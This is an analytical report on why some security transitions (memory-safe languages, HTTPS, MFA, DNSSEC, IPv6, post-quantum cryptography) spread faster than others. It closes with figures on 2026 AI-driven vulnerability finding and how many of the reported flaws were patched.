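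A Rust programmer who made the same mistake would usually find out before the program ran. The compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that writes to a fixed position outside a list, such as the sixth place in a list of five. If the position depends on data that arrives later, such as a number the user types, the compiler adds a check that stops the program before it writes outside the list. Rust also rejects code that could use a piece of memory after the program has released it, another common error. Programmers can mark a passage "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware.

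Bradley and Sastry attribute 70% of vulnerabilities to memory errors, a share typical of large C and C++ codebases. Google described it as the industry norm in 2024, and its own figure for Android in 2019 was 76%. Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas put the share for the Linux kernel at about two thirds in 2019, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) applies the 70% to software vulnerabilities in general, which is probably too broad, since much software is written in languages that already prevent most of these errors.

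### Android's record

Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors then fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The share of flaws that involve memory can fall because other kinds become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019. Google expected 36 for 2024, a fall of 84%, based on the 27 it had recorded by September. If the counts and the percentages cover the same flaws, other kinds rose from about 70 to about 114 over the same period, which added to the fall in the memory share. Had other flaws stayed at 70, the 2024 share would have been 34%.

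The team achieved this while leaving most of its old code in place. In 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages, and their share is over 70% according to an undated page from the Android Open Source Project. Even new code moved to Rust slowly. Vander Stoep compares how many lines of Rust and C++ Google's own programmers added to Android, minus the lines they deleted. Rust's total was tiny until 2022, roughly equal to that of C++ in 2024 and slightly ahead in the first nine months of 2025. Nearly half of this growth was still in C++ six years after the change of policy.

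### Why flaws fell faster than old code disappeared

Programmers find and fix flaws over time, so old code tends to contain fewer of them than new code. Google cites a 2022 study of open-source software that found most vulnerabilities in new or recently modified code, and reports the same pattern in Android. The time a flaw survives roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is L years, then after t years:

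share of flaws remaining = e^(−t/L)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google uses for its own projects, 13.5% of them remain after five years. New code therefore has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The open-source study found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4.

Suppose a project's new code adds 100 memory flaws a year, and its developers find and fix a third of all flaws each year, which is close to the rate implied by Google's average flaw lifetime. The total settles at 300 flaws before each year's fixes and 200 after. The project then switches to Rust for new code without rewriting the old code. The table compares an immediate switch with one phased in over five years, in which the number of new flaws per year falls to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then zero. For simplicity, it assumes that Rust code has no memory flaws.

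| Year | Flaws found after an immediate switch | Flaws found during a phased switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 93 |
| 2 | 44 | 82 |
| 3 | 30 | 68 |
| 4 | 20 | 52 |
| 5 | 13 | 35 |

Android's count fell to 16% of its starting level in five years, which is closer to the result for an immediate switch, even though Android switched gradually. Android also did better than Google's more detailed simulation, and Google suggests that parallel work on the safety of Android's C and C++ code may have helped. The change of language therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

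Google concludes that companies do not need to rewrite all their old code. Rewriting a five-year-old component eliminates fewer flaws per hour of work than keeping flaws out of a new one. This weakens the case for large rewriting projects such as the one Bradley and Sastry propose, except where old code is unusually exposed to attack.

### Does the decline hold when AI searches old code?

The Android figures cover flaws that people found, so they depend partly on how hard people looked. In 2023, for example, the number of memory vulnerabilities rose slightly when researchers sent in unusually many reports. The figures also end in 2025, before AI models could search code on a large scale.

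If the exponential pattern is right, AI search should cause only a temporary rise in the number of flaws found. In the example with an immediate switch, 26 flaws remain at the end of year 5. An AI that found all of them in year 6 would double the previous year's count and leave none to find. But the formula assumes that a flaw in old code is as likely to be found in a given year as a flaw in new code. Some old code may have few known flaws only because nobody has examined it for years, so the number left could be much higher than 26.

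Some such flaws exist. LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026) describes three kernel vulnerabilities that people found with AI tools in the spring of 2026, all in versions going back to 4.14, from 2017. Three cases are too few to show how many more there are. The number of changes to the kernel also rose, from the usual 13,000 or 14,000 per release to 19,671 for version 7.4. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) links the increase to AI-generated bug reports and fixes, but these figures do not separate old code from new.

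There is still a good argument for writing new code in Rust, because doing so limits how many flaws there are to find, no matter who is looking. The argument for leaving old code alone is weaker than it was in 2024, because it depended on attackers finding old flaws about as slowly as defenders did.

Readers of Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* asked why anyone needs Rust if AI can find the mistakes in C. One commenter replied that attackers can exploit a flaw between its discovery and the release of a patch. An error that the compiler rejects never ships, so it leaves no such gap and users have no patch to install.

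### How much better is Rust than C++?

By 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, which it fixed before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for Android's C and C++.

The gap between Rust and C++ is so large that it hardly matters that the Rust figure rests on a single flaw. Even if Google was lucky and the expected number was five or six, the rate would be about 1 per million lines. About 4% of the Rust code is marked "unsafe". If those 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C++, they alone should have produced around 200 vulnerabilities. Most of the Rust is only a few years old, so people have had less time to find its flaws, though Google estimates that half of all flaws are found within two years.

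Rust also seemed to make development smoother. Google's programmers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the programmers wrote in both languages.

These results are weaker evidence than the flaw counts because Google chose which code to write in Rust. If its programmers tended to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old and complicated ones, the C++ changes would have needed more review and failed more often in any language. Most of the improvement in review time came between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience, so a company that starts now may have to wait for the same benefit.

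### Linux, browsers and embedded devices

Linux runs most servers and underlies Android, and all its code is public, so anyone can measure its adoption of Rust. It accepted Rust as an experiment in version 6.1, in late 2022, and its maintainers made it permanent in December 2025, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025). The newest count, in sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, found 114,347 lines of Rust on 30 June 2026, or 0.4% of the kernel's 30.5 million lines of code. The kernel gained about four times as many lines in version 7.2 alone.

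The kernel's Rust code has grown quickly from this tiny base. A post in *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, says that it more than quadrupled in a year, excluding code imported from elsewhere. Another participant, tux3 (2026), found that Rust's share of the kernel rose from 0.08% to 0.30% over four releases. That second count probably includes a large imported library, which slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Rust for Linux* (2025) show separately.

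The share of lines probably understates the effect on security. A single AMD graphics driver accounts for 6.35 million lines, including large files of generated hardware definitions, and most computers never load it. Binder, the component that Android's apps and services use to communicate, is far smaller but runs on billions of devices. Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026) reports that Binder now has a Rust version and that Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, expects the C version to "go away soon".

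Kroah-Hartman also says some parts of the kernel will accept new drivers only in Rust. Like Google, he opposes rewriting existing C code. In May 2026 he estimated that Rust would eliminate 60% of the kernel's bugs, and by July he was saying it would have caught 80% of the kernel's past recorded vulnerabilities. These figures are one expert's impressions, and they cover bugs such as forgotten locks, which Rust can prevent but which are not always memory errors.

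In December 2025 the Linux kernel's maintainers recorded the first vulnerability in its Rust code and, on the same day, 159 in its C code. LWN's *Quotes of the week* quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that the Rust flaw could only cause a crash. The two counts are very weak evidence about which language is safer, because Rust then made up only about 0.14% of the kernel.

So far, kernel programmers have used Rust mostly for new device drivers, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026). Replies to tux3 explain that the core is harder because Linux runs on some old or unusual processors that Rust's compiler does not support, so using Rust in the core would end support for those machines. Users also receive the new code after a delay. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, agreed to turn on Rust in its kernel only in late 2025, and most of its users will get it with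 the next stable release.

Current figures for the share of code in memory-safe languages are much harder to find for Windows or the major browsers. In Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, Google has replaced the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. These are sensible places to start because they handle unvetted data from websites. Google has also used Rust for years in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware.

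Other makers of embedded devices, such as cars and industrial machines, seem interested in memory-safe languages. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026), an advertorial, reports a survey of more than 500 decision-makers who ranked Ada, SPARK and Rust highest for safety and security. The survey measured opinion, and the advertorial doesn't say what share of code is written in these languages. The US Department of Defense alone has billions of lines of old C and C++, according to MIT.

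### Government roadmaps

In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK urged software makers to publish memory-safety roadmaps (CISA, 2023). A roadmap should explain how the company will change its development process to reduce and eventually eliminate memory-safety flaws. Companies also need a plan for the open-source code in their products, which other people maintain. CISA and its partners published a further guide on that problem in June 2024 (Friedman, 2024, *CISA, partners release findings from investigation into memory safety code risks*).

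CISA and the FBI later recommended that companies publish a memory-safety plan by 1 January 2026. *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024) has a headline that makes this sound like a deadline for abandoning both languages. Some companies have since described their plans, but CISA had issued no overall count by May 2026, so it is unclear how many met the deadline. A published plan would also not show how much code a company had replaced.

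Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran CISA's wider campaign for safer software, have left the agency. They helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products, and in November 2026 they launched their own organisation to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

### Why full replacement would take decades

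Suppose that from today programmers wrote all new code in memory-safe languages and nobody removed or rewrote any old code. A codebase that doubles every six years, the rate in Google's simulation, would be half memory-safe after six years and 90% memory-safe after about 20. Its 10-to-90 time would be about 19 years, nearly three times that of HTTPS. Linux grows more slowly. It gained 1.3% in the release that sk measured, so at five or six releases a year it would double in about ten years and have a 10-to-90 time of about 31 years. Deleting old code would shorten these times, and continuing to write C would lengthen them.

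In 2025, Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and 20 other computer security specialists wrote that full adoption of memory-safe systems would probably take decades. Their estimate covers both memory-safe languages and new hardware that blocks memory errors in existing programs. In the meantime, Okhravi favours partial protections, such as software that keeps moving a program's code around in memory so that attackers cannot easily locate it. The estimate predates the AI systems of 2026, although researchers were already developing AI tools to translate C into Rust.

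The specialists also want a common standard for memory safety, with different deadlines for different kinds of system, so that buyers can demand memory safety without specifying a language. For a fighter jet, Okhravi suggests making the flight-control and weapons software memory-safe within about five years and allowing longer for the rest.

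## What separated the fast transitions from the slow ones?

HTTPS is the only one of the five rollouts that has come close to finishing.

| Rollout | First standard or product | Serious push | Latest share | Growth and 10-to-90 time | Main accelerator | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Product 1994, specification 2000 | 2014 | 95% of Chrome page loads on Windows, October 2025 | About 6.6 years (range 4–7) | Free automatic certificates, hosts' defaults, browser pressure | Cost and effort of certificates |
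| Multi-factor authentication | Hardware tokens, 1980s; no single standard | 2021 (uncertain) | "Almost half" of Microsoft directory users, December 2025 | 5–8 points a year; 12–15 years (projection) | Providers that refuse sign-ins without it | Each person has to enrol |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | 2008–2010 | 7% of domains, 2025 | About 0.6 points a year; no usable estimate | Registry discounts, operators' defaults | Little gain for owners, outages after mistakes |
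| IPv6 | 1995, revised 1998 | 2011–2012 | 50% of Google's users, March 2026; 42% of all users by APNIC's estimate, April 2026 | About 3 points a year; 27 years at that pace (projection) | New mobile networks, national programmes | Address sharing |
| Memory-safe languages | Java 1995, stable Rust 2015 | 2019, at Android | Under 30% of Android's code (undated); 0.4% of the Linux kernel's, June 2026 | 19–31 years if all new code is memory-safe (calculation) | Company rules for new code | The amount of old code |

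Only the HTTPS time is based on measurements from most of the rise in adoption. The times for MFA and IPv6 assume that recent growth will continue, and the time for memory-safe languages is calculated from how fast codebases grow. The two DNSSEC estimates are too far apart to be useful. MFA has no obvious start date, so the table uses 2021, the year Google began enrolling people by the million.

HTTPS was far ahead of IPv6 on Cloudflare's network in 2025, although one was measured by connections and the other by requests. According to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*, over 95% of connections used HTTPS. Less than a third of requests used IPv6, even counting only sites that supported both IPv4 and IPv6.

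### Why nobody wants to go first

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) offers an economic explanation for slow starts. In their model, each user faces a fixed cost to adopt a technology, and the benefit depends on the share of users who already have it. People adopt only when the benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit is close to zero at first, nobody adopts, even if everyone would gain by adopting together.

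They use a benefit curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. Setting B(x) equal to c gives the tipping point, the share above which adoption continues without help:

tipping point = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

Suppose M is 3. The tipping point is 33% if adopting costs 2, and 9% if it costs 1. Halving the cost therefore reduces how far someone has to push adoption by almost three quarters. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a curve for any of the five rollouts, and real users differ in their costs and benefits.

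Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a technology past the tipping point:

- A global mandate penalises everyone who does not adopt.
- A partial mandate does the same to a smaller group, in the hope that others will follow.
- Bundling ties the technology to something people already want. Browsers did this when they reserved features for HTTPS sites.
- One organisation may be large enough to benefit from adopting alone, as the Indian mobile operator Jio did with IPv6.
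- Several organisations can agree to adopt together.
- A subsidy lowers the cost, as free certificates did for HTTPS and registry discounts did for DNSSEC.

A mandate can work on the companies it covers without spreading much further. By 2006, Visa and Mastercard had required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it became common among merchants and banks, but few other sites adopted it. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, when .com alone had 40 million domain names.

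Technologies that prove who sent a message face an extra difficulty. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. It is a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Unless Bob knows which is true, he has to either accept unsigned email, which makes signatures nearly useless, or reject it and miss genuine email from everyone who hasn't adopted them. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would solve this problem by giving domains a secure place to announce which technologies they had adopted. But DNSSEC proved as hard to get started as those technologies.

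### What internet engineers learned

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), published by a committee that advises on the internet's technical standards, the Internet Architecture Board, compared successful and unsuccessful protocols. It concluded that what mattered most at the start was that a protocol met a real need and benefited early adopters even if the rest of the internet did not support it. Technical quality mattered much less, so fast adoption is weak evidence that a security measure is any good. WEP, an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread widely because each network's owner could turn it on independently and had no alternative.

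*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) adds that the benefits should exceed the costs for each organisation that has to act, not just in total. IPv6 failed this test for internet providers and websites. To encourage adoption, South Korea and Japan offered tax breaks, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but few of these measures had much effect.

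Coordinating worked better than moving alone. At World IPv6 Launch, competing companies turned on IPv6 together, which reduced the risk that any one of them would lose customers to its rivals if something broke.

### Testing the explanations

The theory and the five rollouts suggest seven factors that might make a transition fast: a benefit to lone adopters, the lack of a substitute, compatibility with old systems, a control point, automation, defaults and enforced penalties. Each factor has at least one counterexample.

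It helps a technology get started if adopters benefit before anyone else adopts it, but the technology may still spread slowly. DNSSEC and IPv6 do little for a lone adopter, and both have spread slowly. But MFA protects an account as soon as its owner turns it on, and about half of Microsoft's directory users still lack it. A company that writes new code in Rust also benefits immediately, yet HTTPS spread faster than both MFA and Rust, even though much of its benefit went to a site's visitors.

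Substitutes help explain why IPv6 and DNSSEC spread slowly. Network operators could share IPv4 addresses instead of adopting IPv6, and Thaler and Aboba treat address sharing as a model of easy deployment because each operator could install it alone. Randomised queries, and later HTTPS, were substitutes for DNSSEC. However, a technology can lack a good substitute and still spread slowly. Nothing else removes memory errors from new code as thoroughly as a memory-safe language, yet the Linux kernel is still almost entirely in C.

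Compatibility lets people switch at different times, but it doesn't guarantee a fast transition. Websites could offer encrypted and unencrypted versions side by side, whereas IPv6 could not communicate directly with IPv4. Yet DNSSEC has spread more slowly than IPv6, even though it is compatible with older resolvers, which ignore the signatures. Compatibility also makes switching less urgent, because people who do nothing can carry on as before. Thaler notes that the old system may even keep growing during a long overlap, which makes it harder to remove. Meanwhile, attackers can choose whichever system is weaker.

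#### Control points and defaults

A control point is an actor, such as a browser maker or cloud provider, whose single decision changes the behaviour of very many others. All five rollouts had their fastest growth where such an actor took the decision:

- Hosting companies turned on HTTPS for millions of sites.
- GitHub required two-factor login from its contributors.
- Google and Cloudflare accounted for about half of the users whose resolvers checked DNSSEC signatures.
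- Jio brought IPv6 to most of its subscribers.
- Google chose the languages for Android's new code.

A company at a control point also needs a reason to act. GoDaddy had signed almost none of its domains with DNSSEC, while OVH, which signed them by default, had signed nearly half. This is better evidence than a comparison between HTTPS and DNSSEC, because both companies were deploying the same technology. Ozment and Schechter had expected registrars and DNS operators to offer DNSSEC if customers asked for it, and noted that one registrar offering it would make it available to anyone. They were right about availability, but most domain owners never asked for it.

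Automation reduces the work a control point has to do, but someone still has to decide to use the automation. Let's Encrypt opened in 2015, but the number of sites without HTTPS began its fastest decline in 2017, after hosts had adopted Let's Encrypt and browsers had added warnings. Similarly, automating the last manual step of DNSSEC setup would do little for domain owners who have not started the process.

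Defaults can spread a feature among people who have never heard of it. Thaler describes Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets network equipment report congestion without discarding data. Makers of server software set their products to use it whenever a visitor's computer requested it. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from 11% in 2011 to 65% in late 2014. But most computers were not yet set to request it, so far fewer connections used the feature than could have. A default may also cover only some users, as with OVH's automatic HTTPS, which applied only to new sites.

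#### Penalties

A penalty works well when whoever sets the rule can refuse service to those who break it. GitHub could restrict the accounts of programmers who missed its deadline for two-factor authentication, and nearly all of those it required to enrol during 2023 did so. The US government's IPv6 deadlines carried no automatic penalty, and as of October 2025 no agency had announced meeting the final one.

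Penalties are not always necessary. Several European registries, for example, achieved high DNSSEC adoption by offering small discounts. Penalties work less well on people who can leave. A shopping site that refuses customers without a passkey may lose them.

The most consistent pattern in the five cases is that adoption grew fastest when whoever ran a control point had a reason to act, could easily make the change for other people, and could either leave the old system as a fallback or refuse service to those who did not switch. Memory-safe languages fit this pattern least well. Google can set a rule for Android's new code, but it cannot convert existing C++ to Rust by changing a setting.

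### A sixth case: post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, provides a test of this pattern. An HTTPS connection begins with key agreement, in which the browser and the server exchange numbers from which both can calculate the same secret key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the key from the older kind of exchange. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built.

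Post-quantum encryption took years to prepare, and Chrome's first experiment began in July 2016, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). A larger test with Cloudflare in 2018 broke a small but significant share of connections because the browser's first message had become too large for a single network packet. Some firewalls and other equipment were built on the wrong assumption that it would always fit in one. Google asked the manufacturers to fix their products. Cloudflare estimates that without these faults, Chrome could have introduced the technology about five years earlier.

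Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022, but this had little effect until browsers supported it too. In early 2024, about 1.8% of human traffic to Cloudflare used it. Chrome made it the default on desktop in March 2024, and Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktop did the same that November. Apple began including it in new operating system versions in autumn 2025. The share of human traffic using it passed 50% in the last week of October 2025.

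Almost nobody involved had to do anything, because their browsers updated automatically and Cloudflare had already changed the servers. If one side lacked the new method, the connection used only the old one. Otherwise it used both, so a flaw in the new mathematics would leave the connection no less safe than before.

The log-odds formula gives a 10-to-90 time of about two years for the rise from 1.8% to 50%, compared with 6.6 years for HTTPS. Growth has since slowed. Cloudflare (2026) reported over 65% in April 2026, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives 73% in early December. The readings since October 2025 imply a 10-to-90 time of nearly five years. The remaining traffic probably includes many older devices and programs that do not update automatically. The technology took more than nine years from Chrome's first experiment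 to reach half of this traffic.

The spread of post-quantum key agreement supports the importance of control points, defaults and fallbacks, and weakens some of the other explanations. A browser gains nothing from the method unless the server supports it too. A few companies solved this by changing both ends, and Google runs both a browser and many popular servers. Penalties cannot explain the growth, because most governments that have set deadlines for the change chose dates between 2030 and 2035. The companies also moved before the standards were finished. Ristic (2026), in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, notes that the internet's standards body published the last specification needed in August 2026, by which time most human traffic to Cloudflare already used the method.

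#### Servers that nobody updates centrally

Adoption is much lower on systems that the control points do not cover. A visit to a site through Cloudflare often involves two connections, one from the browser to Cloudflare and another from Cloudflare to the customer's own machine, the origin server. In October 2025, when half of human traffic on the first connection had post-quantum protection, only 3.7% of origin servers supported it. Each customer or its supplier has to update the origin server.

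*Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) reports that the share of origin servers supporting post-quantum key agreement had risen to 12.8% by September 2026. That is quick growth from a low base, but early growth was a poor guide to later adoption of IPv6. Cloudflare has automated its side of the work. It tests each origin server daily, chooses the strongest method the server supports, tries it on a small share of traffic and reverses the change if problems increase. Of the first million or so domains in the programme, about 33% now use post-quantum key agreement as their first choice. But Cloudflare can only use methods the origin server already supports, and it cannot install updates on customers' machines.

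Even a company that promotes a security transition may delay its own updates. Valenta and Guthrie admit in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that for four years Cloudflare had put off updating an encryption library in the service that connects to origin servers. When its engineers updated the library in 2026, stricter checks rejected some customers' certificates. They reversed the update on 10 June and released it again after adding an exception.

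Progress also varies among the internet's other protocols. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (Mallick, Kundu and Kompella, 2026) examined nine of them and found that web encryption and the Signal messaging protocol were furthest ahead. IPsec, which companies use to link their offices' networks, had a standard method for post-quantum encryption, but it was little used. Cloudflare made post-quantum encryption generally available in its own IPsec service in spring 2026, after confirming that it worked with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. Cloudflare says the IPsec community had spent years caught between broad compatibility and specialised hardware.

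#### Certificates

The certificates that prove a site's identity rely on digital signatures, which a quantum computer could forge. In October 2025 no public website used a post-quantum certificate, and in December 2026 the 73% of connections that used post-quantum key agreement still relied on conventional certificates.

One reason post-quantum certificates are slow to roll out is the size of their signatures and keys. A first visit to Cloudflare's blog involves five signatures and two public keys, and replacing them with the leading post-quantum type would add about 15 kilobytes to the start of each connection. In an earlier Cloudflare test, 9 extra kilobytes slowed this step by about 15%, and some software and network equipment could not handle certificate data of more than 10 kilobytes. Chrome's target is a slowdown of no more than 10%. Google and Cloudflare are therefore developing a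 new kind of certificate that replaces most of the signatures with a proof of under 800 bytes. Another reason is that certificate authorities need new equipment, audits and changes to industry rules before they can issue post-quantum certificates.

Site owners also have less incentive to adopt post-quantum certificates than post-quantum key agreement. Key agreement protects a connection as soon as both ends use it. A post-quantum certificate does little for a site while browsers still accept old certificates for it, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge one. Signed email has the same problem, since a signature does little to prevent forgery while recipients still accept unsigned messages. At some point browsers have to reject old certificates and cut off sites that have not switched, or find a secure way to tell which sites have. Chrome's plan to stop trusting certain older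 certificates in March 2027 will be an early test of how many site owners act before a deadline that a browser can enforce.

DNSSEC has the same size problem because it was built around small messages. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes post-quantum signatures that are larger than many network packets. Mallick and colleagues place DNSSEC among the protocols with the most serious structural barriers to post-quantum migration.

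The pace may increase. On 3 December 2026 Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, partly because AI had accelerated research. It aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027, but most websites will still have to switch after that.

### What six cases cannot prove

Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and six cases cover at most six of those combinations. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, free automatic certificates made it cheap for hosts to change their defaults, and the resulting growth in HTTPS made it easier for browsers to add warnings. We can't tell from this record how fast HTTPS would have spread with only one of these changes.

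Post-quantum key agreement is not an independent test either. It spread through the same browsers and cloud companies as HTTPS, and it could reach most web traffic only because HTTPS already had. Its success was also known before it was used here as a check. Thaler and Aboba had a similar problem, since they drew their success factors from a small set of case studies they had picked themselves.

The cases can rule out simple claims about what makes adoption fast, because one clear counterexample is enough. The federal IPv6 rollout shows that an official deadline does not guarantee adoption, and MFA shows that a large benefit to each adopter does not guarantee it either. But the cases cannot show how many years a new default or a cheaper fix would save in a different technology.

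## What has AI-driven hardening achieved so far?

AI-driven hardening has a short record, most of it from 2026. An early test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Team Atlanta won with a system that found and patched real flaws in complex open-source projects without human help, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Several of its members then joined the Microsoft team behind MDASH, a tool in which more than 100 specialised AI agents look for flaws and debate whether they are real. MDASH helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*. Google has built similar agents called Big Sleep and CodeMender, and OpenAI introduced one called Aardvark in 2025.

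Anthropic tried its models on Mozilla's Firefox browser before launching Project Glasswing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

### Project Glasswing's figures

In Project Glasswing, partner organisations search their own software and Anthropic scans open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them by May 2026. Only the open-source part has a public count for each step from suspected flaw to patch. The table combines the figures for serious flaws that Anthropic published on 22 May with its public dashboard's totals for all severities on 22 May (Anthropic, 2026) and 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

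| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. As of May, they and Anthropic had found that 90.6% of the suspected serious flaws they checked were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 suspected serious flaws would deserve one. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

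The reported totals include flaws that nobody had checked, because Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers, often at their request. These unchecked flaws made up 1,129 of the reports in May and 3,225 in November.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. The 90-day period had not expired, maintainers lacked capacity, and Anthropic probably misses some patches because it has to search for those that maintainers release without an advisory.

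By the November count, every report in the May columns was more than five months old, well past the 90-day period. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch. Some never needed one, because the report was mistaken or someone else had reported the flaw first, but the early date of the May count still cannot explain most of the shortfall.

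Reports also arrived much faster than patches. Between the May and November counts, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or six to seven reports for every patch. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had responded to 91% of reports by May and 71% by November. The 14% patched share for serious flaws in May is not comparable with the patched share for all flaws in either month, since maintainers probably deal with the worst flaws first.

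In October, Anthropic launched a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review if the maintainers ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic has also changed its disclosure deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after the company reported them, and gives their maintainers 30 more days. For flaws reported from January 2027, the usual disclosure deadline falls to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different models increasingly find the same ones.

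### Faster fixes where the finder owns the code

Organisations that search their own code have fixed far more of what they found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox 150 release while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes patches. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by then. By late November, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

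Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own code immediately, whereas a flaw in an open-source project usually has to be reported to a volunteer through coordinated disclosure. Firefox supports this explanation because its code is also open source, but Mozilla pays staff to maintain it.

But these totals may exaggerate the gap. Neither Claude Security's customers nor Anthropic has said how many flaws they found in their own systems, so nobody can calculate the share they fixed. An internal "security issue" may also be much less serious than a flaw in a library that runs on millions of machines.

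#### Reports that people checked first

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested whether better reports would help open-source maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) gives the steps:

1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
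2. GitHub's security team removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested fix.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said reading and understanding an ordinary report took 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin. At that rate, reading and understanding all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours.

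Microsoft had a similar result with the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 fixes accepted into the kernel from 59 reports, or 64%. For eight of the flaws, the researchers built attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Both shares are about five times Glasswing's 12%, which suggests that careful checking and a proposed fix help. But Anthropic also checks many of its reports and includes a patch where it can, so other differences may contribute to the gap. GitHub chose its six projects from those its security fund already supported, and Linux has many paid developers. Each maintainer in these efforts also had few reports to handle. The results show what well-supported projects can do with tens of reports, but they may not hold for hundreds of projects with thousands.

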